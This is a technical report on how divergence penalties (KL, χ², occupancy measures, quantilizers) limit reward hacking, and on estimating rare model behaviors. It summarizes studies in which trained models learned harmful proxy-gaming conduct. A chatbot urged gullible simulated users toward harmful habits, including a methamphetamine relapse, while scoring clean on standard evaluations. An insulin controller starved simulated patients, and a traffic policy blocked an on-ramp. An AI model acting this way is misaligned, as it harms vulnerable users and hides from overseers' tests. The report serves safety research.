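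A KL penalty and a hard limit on average KL treat rare prompts differently. With a fixed penalty coefficient β, training weighs the divergence on each prompt against the reward on that prompt. Both count in proportion to how often the prompt occurs, so its frequency cancels out, and a behavior needs the same reward advantage to dominate the responses to a rare prompt as to a common one. A hard limit is looser because the policy can stay close to the reference on common prompts and use the whole allowance on rare ones. An average of 0.01 nats would permit 100 nats on one prompt in 10,000.

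### A chatbot that targeted gullible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one environment, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, smoking or violence, and the chatbot replies once. The chatbot also sees a short file on the user's age, occupation, history and character traits.

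"Gameable" simulated users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed the harmful habit, and their files implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other simulated users preferred replies that discouraged it, and their files implied that they were independent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,200 files and opening messages for each kind of user and each of 12 problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with safety training, played the chatbot, and a second copy rated the replies from 1 to 10.

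In each round, the team collected conversations with the current chatbot, labeled the top-rated sixteenth thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs down, and trained on both. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individually rated responses without needing pairs to compare. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage those users' harmful habits. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the project, Carroll (2024) said that the chatbot treated the other 98% appropriately, or much as it had before training. In one example, from a run with 10% gameable users, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would help him through the working week. The chatbot told him to take it when his file listed gullible traits, but suggested exercise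 or meditation when the file listed more self-reliant traits and was otherwise the same.

The paper plots the rates of harm in the 2% run but doesn't state the numbers. The team's LessWrong post, *targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing*, says that the share of gameable users made almost no difference to the amount of harmful behavior toward them. The paper does give rates for a variation in which half the users were gameable and the chatbot could distinguish them only by what they wrote after their opening messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

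These percentages come from GPT-4o-mini's judgments of the conversations. For milder problems such as overspending, the judge counted encouragement as harmful only if it also detected that the user was gullible, so some of the measured gap between the groups in the main runs may come from the judge. The variation with indistinguishable files avoids this problem, and Williams and colleagues estimate that the judge's highest possible rate in that variation was about 85%.

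In another variation, the cue was unrelated to vulnerability. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than it had with the gullible traits. The team suspects that describing a user as gullible makes the original model more careful, which slows the discovery of harmful replies.

### Why a small share of users was enough

The LessWrong post argues that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. This is consistent with using a fixed coefficient, because a prompt's rarity then cancels out. Each round used thousands of conversations, so 2% still meant dozens of gameable users.

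Williams and colleagues describe the original model as almost entirely unproblematic, apart from some cases in a different environment, so training had little harmful behavior to reinforce at first. Yet harmful replies emerged within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The team suggests that KTO picked up on subtle differences among replies that were all acceptable. Training can reward a slightly more indulgent reply in one round and a worse one in the next because encouragement comes in degrees, whereas a test exploit usually either works or fails. The rarity of the final behavior under the reference model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it was for the coding exploits.

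The team reported no KL divergence, so its size in nats is unknown. KTO compares the policy with a reference model through the log ratio of their probabilities, and its β plays a role similar to a KL coefficient. The team set β to 0.1 for most runs, but the divergence can't be calculated from β alone, partly because the published pseudocode does not specify whether the reference stays at the original Llama or moves to the latest chatbot after each round. If the team had logged an average over all users, any divergence confined to 2% of them would have appeared at one-fiftieth of its size.

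The experiment had no real users, and the team wrote the gameable users' preferences into the rating prompt. For overspending, for example, the team told the rater that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The results therefore show what training can do when some users reward harmful replies and the model can recognize those users, but not how many such users exist.

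### What the standard evaluations measured

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and one test of toxic language. On all three, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original. Its scores were 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10, compared with 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12 before training.

Larger tests of the same kind would not have helped, because none of the test prompts came with a file describing a gullible user. The sycophancy tests alone used more than 1,000 questions. If the chatbot had misbehaved with every gameable user, 149 random conversations from the training environment would have had a 95% chance of including at least one case of misbehavior. In the comments on the LessWrong post, a team member guessed that adding the gullible users' traits to the test prompts would raise the scores considerably.

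A KL average has the same weakness if the developer measures it on prompts that lack the cue.

Safety training improved the test scores but hardly reduced harmful behavior in the therapy environment. Mixing examples from a public dataset of harmless and helpful answers into a run in which every user was gameable lowered the scores to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, well below the original model's. Using a language model to judge conversations from the training environment worked better for overt encouragement, but the judge often missed subtler manipulation, such as talking a customer out of a booking after the booking tool had failed. This method also requires access to the training prompts, which outside evaluators rarely have.

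### Counting the ratio instead of its logarithm

The χ² divergence uses the probability ratio itself, where KL uses its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y), summing over every response y.

This equals the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the policy's responses, minus one. For a behavior whose rate goes from q to p, the minimum is (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)). The table compares this minimum with the minimum KL and with the factor by which the behavior's probability rises.

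| Change in the behavior's rate | KL (nats) | χ² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 5% to 90% | 2.4 | 15 | 18 |
| 2% to 100% | 3.9 | 49 | 50 |
| 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million to 100% | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The KL divergence for turning an occasional compliment into a habit (the second row) is more than 2,000 times as large as for raising a one-in-a-billion behavior to one in 10,000, but the χ² divergence is about the same for both changes.

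A χ² limit therefore restricts rare behaviors much more tightly than a KL limit does. Under a KL limit of 1 nat, a policy can raise a one-in-a-million behavior to about 9.5% of responses, compared with about 0.1% under a χ² limit of 1. In the example at the start of this section, where the behavior becomes certain on one prompt in 10,000, the average χ² over prompts is about 100. But χ² logged for each batch would still not show the change in nine batches out of ten, because those batches contain no affected prompt.

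Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply χ² to preference optimization, in which a model learns from a fixed set of compared responses. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to keep the model from exploiting errors in what it learns from those comparisons. The reason lies in how errors grow when the policy moves. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward over the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over the policy's responses is at most

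ε × √(1 + χ²).

KL gives no comparable bound. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except that it overrates one response in 10,000 by 10 points, so that ε is 0.1. A policy can raise those responses to 10% of its output with a KL divergence of 0.6 nats. This inflates its average reward by one point. The χ² divergence is about 100, so the χ² bound on this inflation is almost exactly one point.

Huang and colleagues modify Direct Preference Optimization, a common technique that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model and treats β times the log probability ratio as the reward. They add the ratio itself to its logarithm, which corresponds to penalizing KL plus half of χ². Under a KL penalty alone, the optimal ratio grows exponentially with the reward. With the added term, it eventually grows only linearly. At β = 0.1, a behavior that starts in one in 1,000 responses and has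 a 1-point reward advantage reaches 96% of responses under the KL penalty and about 0.9% under the combined one.

### Quantilizers

A stricter approach is to cap the ratio for every response. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this in a paper presented in 2016. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. An agent that maximizes its score will accept any side effect that the score leaves out. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, ranks by score the actions that a trusted base distribution might produce, keeps the top fraction, and samples from it in proportion to the base probabilities.

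If the agent keeps the top 1/k, each surviving action becomes k times as likely and every other action has probability zero. No action's probability ever rises by more than a factor of k. For any measure of harm that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ k × expected harm under the base distribution.

A quantilizer makes any action at most k times as likely as it is under the base policy, and this limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. With k = 10, a disaster that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the base policy has a probability of at most one in 100 million under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Without the limit, a policy with the same KL divergence could raise the probability of that disaster to about 13%.

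Best-of-n sampling gives a similar guarantee. It can return a particular response only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so selection multiplies that response's probability by at most n. Selecting among 16 responses therefore raises expected harm by a factor of at most 16, even if the reward model is badly wrong.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If the reference model already gives in to mistaken users half the time, a factor of 2 allows the trained model to do so every time. The cap also has to cover the whole episode, because an agent that may double the probability of an action at each of 30 steps can make a particular sequence of actions about a billion times as likely.

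### What stricter limits also block

Limits on χ² or the probability ratio apply equally to rare disasters and rare successes. If a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, a ratio cap of 10 limits its success rate to 20%. Solving the problem every time would require a ratio of 50 and a χ² of 49, both well above what a cautious limit would allow. Training on hard problems is largely meant to make rare successes common, so a tight cap would prevent much of the intended improvement.

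Ordinary changes of style are also a problem, because the limits apply to the probabilities of exact responses, and small changes multiply over many tokens. When the divergence over a whole response is 10 nats, the typical probability ratio is about 22,000. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, so it would also be at least about 22,000, even if the policy had only become a little more formal. A developer could instead apply the limit to the rate of a behavior, or to the states an agent visits, but would then have to decide in advance what to count.

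The cap also does little to prevent omissions. If the reference model warns a user about a danger in 90% of its replies, a policy can stop warning entirely by making the other replies 10 times as likely, which a cap of 10 permits. The therapy chatbot learned to drop warnings, among other things.

Finally, these measures are hard to estimate. The policy that raises a behavior from one in a billion responses to one in 10,000 has a true χ² of 10, but a sample of 1,000 of its responses has only about a 10% chance of containing the behavior. The estimated χ² is close to zero if the sample contains no cases and about 100 if it contains one, so it is almost never near 10. Sampling from the reference model would be worse, since the behavior appears there once in a billion responses.

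### How many clean samples are enough

Checking outputs directly has a similar limit. If a behavior occurs at rate p, the chance that n independent responses all lack it is (1 − p)^n. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence requires that chance to be below 5%, which takes about 30,000 responses without a single case. Ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. Even after 30,000 clean responses, the rate could be just under one in 10,000, which would mean nearly 10,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

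The calculation also assumes that the sampled prompts match those in deployment and that the checker detects every case. A checker that misses half the cases doubles the number of responses needed. If the collection leaves out a type of prompt, drawing more samples from it does not make up for the omission.

Evaluators can search for prompts that produce the behavior, or fine-tune the model to draw it out. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that both approaches can mislead. A search may find cases too rare to come up in practice, and may miss real ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early. They propose forecasting instead. For each prompt in a modest test set, they estimate how likely the model is to show the behavior under repeated sampling. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations,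 to predict how risks will grow as the number of prompts rises to deployment scale.

Such a forecast can give early warning of a behavior that appears in none of the sampled responses, because it can use prompts on which the behavior has a small but measurable probability. It works only if the most dangerous test prompts help predict the behavior on even more dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and people may use the model in new settings. They suggest updating forecasts during deployment as more evidence arrives.

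### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Other researchers try to calculate the probability of a specific rare output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) test such methods on very small transformers. The methods estimate how often a given token will be the model's top choice when the inputs come from a known distribution. For models this small, the researchers could find the true answer by brute force, using about 4 billion random inputs.

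Two of their methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the token more likely, then give each one a lower weight to correct for the search. Another method records the model's internal activations just before it produces a token, splits each recording into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs, so that n recordings yield n² artificial ones. On two of the models, importance sampling had an average error about half to two-thirds lower than that of a constant guess. The recombination method's error was 28% and 41% lower.

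Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the earlier scoring adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer who needed the estimates would not have. They retested the methods without this adjustment on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they may not be.

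The paper's own method breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It starts with a population of artificial activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the top choice. It discards those below a threshold, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the population passed the threshold in each of six rounds, the estimate would be one in a million. A fitted statistical model of normal activations guides the changes.

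The new method's estimates were centered closest to the true values, but they varied more from token to token than those of the recombination method. Some of its estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute mainly to a poor fit between the statistical model and the real activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because its errors were usually overestimates. Someone checking for a catastrophic behavior might reasonably prefer it.

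These tests involve a single token, models of at most four layers and a fixed rule for choosing the output, so they are very different from a chatbot encouraging a relapse. Parulekar and Liu describe two newer approaches for complete responses. Angell and colleagues (2026) alter a model's activations to make it misbehave more often, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results to estimate how often the original would misbehave. This needs far fewer samples than drawing from the original, but it estimates the probability for only one prompt at a time. Dorman and colleagues (2026) sample whole responses from a distribution tilted toward the rare event, which requires generating many full sequences.

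Each of these methods first needs a definition of the behavior and a source of prompts. To catch the chatbot that learned to target users who like red, an evaluator would have to include users' favorite colors in the prompts without knowing that the colors mattered.

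## An insulin controller with nearly normal doses and abnormal glucose

A chatbot that encourages a relapse does harm in a single reply. A policy that treats a patient, drives a car or operates a computer over many steps can also do harm gradually, through changes so small that each action looks normal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated insulin controller.

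The controller reads the blood glucose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and sets the insulin dose. The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, while the proxy reward prioritizes the monetary cost of insulin. The reference model, which the paper calls the *base policy*, is a network trained to imitate a conventional controller that the simulator's designers tuned.

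Because insulin costs money, a policy trained on the proxy learns to give slightly less of it. The paper plots typical doses for this policy and the base policy, and the two distributions are close. The glucose levels differ more, and under the trained policy they typically lie far outside the healthy range.

### How small shortfalls add up

In a simplified example, suppose the base policy's doses vary randomly around the right amount, and the trained policy's doses vary just as much but average a tenth of a standard deviation less. If both are normally distributed, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between their means, measured in standard deviations, which is 0.1²/2, or 0.005 nats per dose. If no shortfall is ever made up, the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of doses, while random variation in the total grows only with the square root of that number.

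| Doses | KL summed over doses (nats) | Shortfall, in standard deviations of the base policy's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 900 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2,500 | 12.5 | 5 |

After 2,500 doses, the patient has almost certainly received less total insulin than the base policy would ever have given, although no single dose would look odd. In a real patient, insulin wears off, and a controller gives more when glucose is high. But if the trained policy always gives a little less than the base policy would at the same reading, glucose will tend to settle at a higher level.

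These results are consistent with the data-processing bound, which limits the change in any outcome by the KL divergence of the whole episode. The divergence between the two distributions of total insulin is half the squared shortfall, which exactly equals the value in the middle column. The episode's divergence is large, but the average per step is small, and Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the standard penalty uses that average.

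The summed divergence has the opposite fault, because it also counts changes that cancel out. A policy that alternates between doses a tenth of a standard deviation too high and a tenth too low accumulates the same 12.5 nats over 2,500 doses, but the patient receives the right total on average.

### Counting where the policy goes

An *occupancy measure* records how often a policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action. For state s and action a, it is

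μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over every step t at which the policy is in s and takes a.

The discount factor γ is below 1 and gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. Laidlaw and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for the insulin controller. A policy's average reward is the reward of each state-action pair weighted by how often the policy visits that pair, so it depends only on the policy's occupancy measure. In the glucose task, the occupancy measure shows what share of the time the patient spends at each glucose level, so a policy cannot make the patient ill without changing the occupancy measure.

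The per-step average only loosely limits the shift. If an episode stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, the state and action at the stopping point follow the occupancy measure. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between two policies' occupancy measures cannot exceed their expected total divergence up to that point, which is the discounted per-step average divided by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, that is 100 times the average. An average of 0.005 nats therefore allows up to 0.5 nats between occupancy measures, and by Pinsker's inequality the share of time spent at unhealthy levels could change by as much as 50 percentage points.

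### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a penalty that guarantees something about the true reward, so they had to define a reasonable proxy. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

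Another of their environments, a traffic simulator, shows how a proxy can meet this definition and still fail. The designers want short commutes but reward average speed, which is correlated with short commutes under ordinary driving. A policy trained on speed alone stops a car on the on-ramp indefinitely. Highway traffic then never has to slow for merging cars, but everyone behind the stopped car has to wait. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under ordinary driving did not reveal the problem.

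The definition also applies to learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error over the base policy's outputs is 5% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.95. But a proxy can meet the definition and still be wrong by any amount in states that the base policy never reaches.

Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The paper proves that

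true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ),

where χ² is the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures of the trained and base policies. The proof is short. Standardize both rewards and subtract r times the true one from the proxy. Under the base policy, the difference has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Huang and colleagues used for errors in a reward model, then limits the difference's average under the trained policy to √((1 − r²) × χ²). Rearranging gives the bound. It applies only if the trained policy never visits a state-action pair that the base policy never visits.

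With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the guaranteed true gain is (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. If the policy has to move farther for the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and the policy may be worse than the base. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, later derived the exact worst case, which is a gain of 0.8 in the first example and a loss of 0.24 in the second.

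A weak proxy makes the original bound nearly useless. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if the gain exceeds √(1 − r²) times √χ². At a correlation r of 0.8, a policy needs more than 60% of the largest proxy gain possible for its divergence, and at 0.3 it needs more than 95%. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some environments the bound is never positive even though a better policy exists.

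Maximizing the bound amounts to maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A developer who does not know the true reward does not know r either, so in practice they have to try several values of λ.

### Why a penalty on actions gives no such bound

Almost all penalties on action distributions fail to guarantee an improvement over the base policy, according to a second theorem in the paper. The theorem covers a broad family of divergences that includes KL and χ², averaged over discounted steps and scaled by any increasing function. For any such penalty, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the base policy after the penalty is subtracted but earns less true reward.

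The proof constructs an example with a good state, where the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is −1, and a bad state, where the values are reversed. Two other states, where the rewards agree, bring the overall correlation between the two rewards to r. A policy can move from the good state to the bad one but cannot return. With γ at 0.99, the base policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1% per step and divides its discounted time equally between the two states. The trained policy leaves with a probability of 2% per step and spends about two thirds of its discounted time in the bad state. At each step in the good state, the KL divergence of its action distribution from the base policy's is only 0.0039 nats.

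If the horizon is lengthened by setting γ to 0.999, and the two policies leave with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the trained policy still spends two thirds of the time in the bad state, but the divergence per step is ten times smaller. A KL penalty would need a coefficient of about 250 to cancel the gain in proxy reward at the first horizon, and about 2,600 at the second. For any coefficient fixed in advance, there can be a task long enough that the penalty no longer cancels the gain.

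The theorem covers penalties fixed in advance, so it doesn't rule out tuning one for a particular environment. It also depends on averaging the divergences. In this example their discounted *sum* is about 0.065 × (1 − r) nats at either horizon, so a penalty on the sum would not shrink as the task got longer. It would still penalize harmless variation, as it does with the alternating doses.

### Estimating the divergence with a second network

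A policy's network outputs its action probabilities, but the network alone is not enough to calculate how often the policy reaches a given glucose level, because that also depends on the patient. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a *discriminator*, to predict which policy a state-action pair came from.

The method, called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), begins each round of training with episodes from both policies. The discriminator sees equal amounts of each and learns to give high outputs to pairs from the trained policy and low outputs to pairs from the base policy. If it gives a pair a 90% chance of having come from the trained policy, that pair is 0.9/0.1, or nine, times as common under the trained policy. With ORPO's loss function, a perfectly trained discriminator's output d is the logarithm of this ratio, and the average of eᵈ − 1 over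 the trained policy's samples estimates χ². The software then subtracts an amount proportional to the estimated ratio from each step's proxy reward, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy.

Exponentiating a network's output can cause numerical errors, so the team capped the penalty on any one step and, when estimating χ², dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end. Training broke down without the cap, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed little. In the glucose task, the team also compared the discriminator's output with the exact log ratio for one policy, and the two matched well.

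### Glucose, traffic and chat

The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Each entry is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength the team tried, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −72.6 ± 0.0 | −2.28 ± 0.00 | 16.37 ± 0.00 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 ± 1.6 | −57.38 ± 3.53 | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
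| Proxy, KL on actions | −73.4 ± 8.3 | −1.33 ± 0.05 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Proxy, χ² on actions | −74.8 ± 11.8 | −1.29 ± 0.10 | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| Proxy, KL on state-action occupancy | −48.9 ± 0.5 | −1.25 ± 0.06 | |
| Proxy, χ² on state-action occupancy | −47.6 ± 0.6 | −1.15 ± 0.05 | |
| True reward | −43.4 ± 0.8 | −0.93 ± 0.11 | |

Without a penalty, the insulin controller's score was about eight times as bad as the base policy's. Penalties on actions prevented this, but the median run did not beat the base policy at any of the 21 strengths tested. A χ² penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, and a KL penalty on occupancy closed 81%. For glucose, then, it mattered whether the penalty measured actions or where the policy goes, but the choice between KL and χ² made little difference. The paper reports rewards rather than divergences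 for these runs, so we don't know how many nats the harmful policy diverged from the base policy.

The traffic results are less dramatic because penalties on actions already worked well there. One likely reason is that a car blocking an on-ramp stays still for many steps when the base policy would drive, so its actions differ clearly from the base policy's.

All of these scores depend on choosing the penalty strength well. The χ² occupancy penalty beat the glucose base policy at three of the seven strengths tested, which span a factor of five. As Liu and colleagues object, the team chose the best strength using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

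The chat column comes from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A very small reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. The median score for χ² was 0.13 points higher than for KL, but this was less than the spread of the KL runs, so the medians alone are weak evidence that χ² is better. χ² had a clearer advantage in reliability, with median scores above the base policy's at five of nine χ² strengths, covering a hundredfold range, compared with two of nine KL strengths. When GPT-4o-mini compared responses with the base model's, it preferred those from the χ² models 52% to 54% of the time across the five runs. The range for KL was 12% to 54% because one run ended in reward hacking.

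### From single replies to agents

The chat experiment did not test occupancy measures because they add nothing in single-turn chat, where each episode is one prompt and one response. If the state is the prompt, the policy cannot influence which states it visits, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy divergence equals the ordinary divergence between responses. For KL, this also holds when each token is a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given partial text.

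They expected the two measures to differ once developers trained language models over several turns or with tools. For KL divergence, adding turns is not enough to make them differ. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a method for training conversational agents, defines the state as the full history of the conversation, and each history can be reached in only one way. Given the same history, a customer's reply or a tool's output has the same probability under both policies, so it cancels out of the ratio of the policies' probabilities. The KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the divergences between responses. *State-OPD* (2026) already trains agents on an undiscounted sum of this kind, although it measures the distance to a teacher model rather than the starting model.

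An occupancy penalty would add something for agents if it described the state more coarsely, for example by the files on a disk or the bookings in a database. Some training systems already check such a state. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), tool-using agents are rewarded based on tests of the environment at the end of an episode, regardless of the transcript. A penalty based on the same information would let a coding agent reword its explanations freely, but would increase if the agent left a modified test file more often than the reference model does.

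The KL penalty could still be small if the reference model sometimes leaves such a file. Someone would also have to decide beforehand to include test files in the description of the state.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have tried an occupancy penalty against reward hacking in a multi-turn or tool-using language model, so the case for using one on agents rests on simulators and a gridworld. Theoretical work on training these models does use occupancy measures. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) defines them for a language model's states, actions and whole trajectories, and *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bounds how far they shift between an old policy and a new one within a single turn. The bound assumes that both policies start from the same history, so it leaves out the kind of drift across turns that harmed the simulated patient.

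### When the base policy is poor

The insulin controller started from a base policy that already kept patients fairly healthy, and the penalty discourages moving away from it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that divergence penalties depend on a good enough reference policy, and they study cases where none is available. Their method instead corrects the proxy reward. It collects preferences between episodes from a policy trained on the proxy and episodes from a reference policy that may be mediocre, then learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards the proxy had set too high. On benchmarks from the same family, it did as well as or better than the other methods they tried for learning or repairing a reward. Unlike an occupancy penalty, it needs people to judge the episodes.

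If the base policy is weak, there may be no penalty strength that works. Suppose the ideal policy earns 1 point more proxy reward than the base at a divergence of 1 from it, and a hacking policy earns 10 points more than the base at a divergence of 4. The ideal policy scores higher than the base only if the penalty is below 1 point per unit of divergence. It scores higher than the hacking policy only if the penalty is above (10 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 3 points per unit.

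Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this conflict in four gridworlds. For each world, they trained three policies with ten seeds each: a safe policy in a version without the exploit, a hacking policy on the proxy reward, and an ideal policy on the true reward. Then they checked whether any strength of occupancy penalty ranked the ideal policy first. In a task where a switch inflates the reward for collecting rocks, no strength did so in any seed. In a tomato-watering task where a bucket makes every plant look watered, a suitable strength existed in at most three of the ten seeds. The penalty did best in a task with a supervisor who is sometimes absent. There, a suitable strength existed in all ten seeds or in about half, depending on how they turned the trained networks into policies.

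A penalty could fail this test and still be useful, because the team compared three finished policies and did not train any with the penalty. Such training might have produced an intermediate policy that improved on the safe one without hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues did train with the penalty on their own version of the tomato task, and the score rose from 5.86 to 9.17. But their base policy had been trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of a random action added, so it was already close to the ideal policy, which is when a distance penalty should work best.

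### When the discriminator is wrong

The penalty's accuracy depends on the estimated ratios. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still visited state-action pairs that the base policy rarely or never visits, which an accurate penalty should strongly discourage. They traced this to the discriminator, which received too few updates in each round to track the changing policy. When they trained it more thoroughly, the policies visited those pairs much less often and did better under the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation.

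The glucose results contain another sign of error. The strongest χ² occupancy penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tested set λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation. No proxy gain can outweigh a penalty of that size if it is computed exactly, so moving away from the base policy could not improve the training objective. Yet the trained policy's median score was −113.3 thousand, well below the base policy's −72.6 thousand. Either the penalty estimate was inaccurate or training was unstable.

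In the glucose task, Liu and colleagues saw no visits to unfamiliar states, and the discriminator's outputs stayed small for every policy they examined. They could not tell whether the policies had really stayed in familiar states, because the discriminator may not have finished learning or may be unable to detect events that almost never appear in the base policy's episodes.

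## Training runs in which divergence tracked behavior

The insulin controller harmed its simulated patient even though its doses stayed close to normal. But in other training runs, KL divergence has been a good guide to how much a model changed. The best evidence concerns two broad quantities, the average quality of a model's answers and the skills it keeps from earlier training.

### True reward as a curve

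Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimizes a proxy. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold," reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons to serve as proxies. They optimized GPT-3 policies, most with 1.2 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n.

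The gold reward rose at first, then leveled off and fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and R the gain in gold reward. The team found that these curves fit well:

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The paper calls them α and β, but this report already uses β for the KL coefficient. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL. Reinforcement learning loses its gain more slowly, with all of it gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

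Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near zero, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried fit or extrapolated worse. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, a was the same for every size, and larger reward models had a lower b, so the gold reward reached a higher peak at a larger KL. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

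These curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-ranked answer at n = 10 was "A sponge," which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. KL predicted the average well, but not the model's answer to this riddle.

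The gold reward also came from another model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold scores and what people want. They warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can actively manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

### Why the square root appears

A short calculation explains the first part of the curve. Suppose that rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(t × reward), as the penalized optimum does with t = 1/β, the rewards still follow a bell curve of the same width, but its center moves up by tσ². The KL divergence is half the squared shift in standard deviations, as it was for the insulin doses. For a divergence of K nats, the gain in average reward is therefore

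σ √(2K).

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that when rewards are bell-shaped, a policy can gain at most 2 standard deviations of reward at a KL divergence of 2 nats, and at most 4 at 8 nats.

They add a second limit, which comes from the data behind the reward model. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses, and the comparisons reveal nothing about any other response. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed

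σ √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

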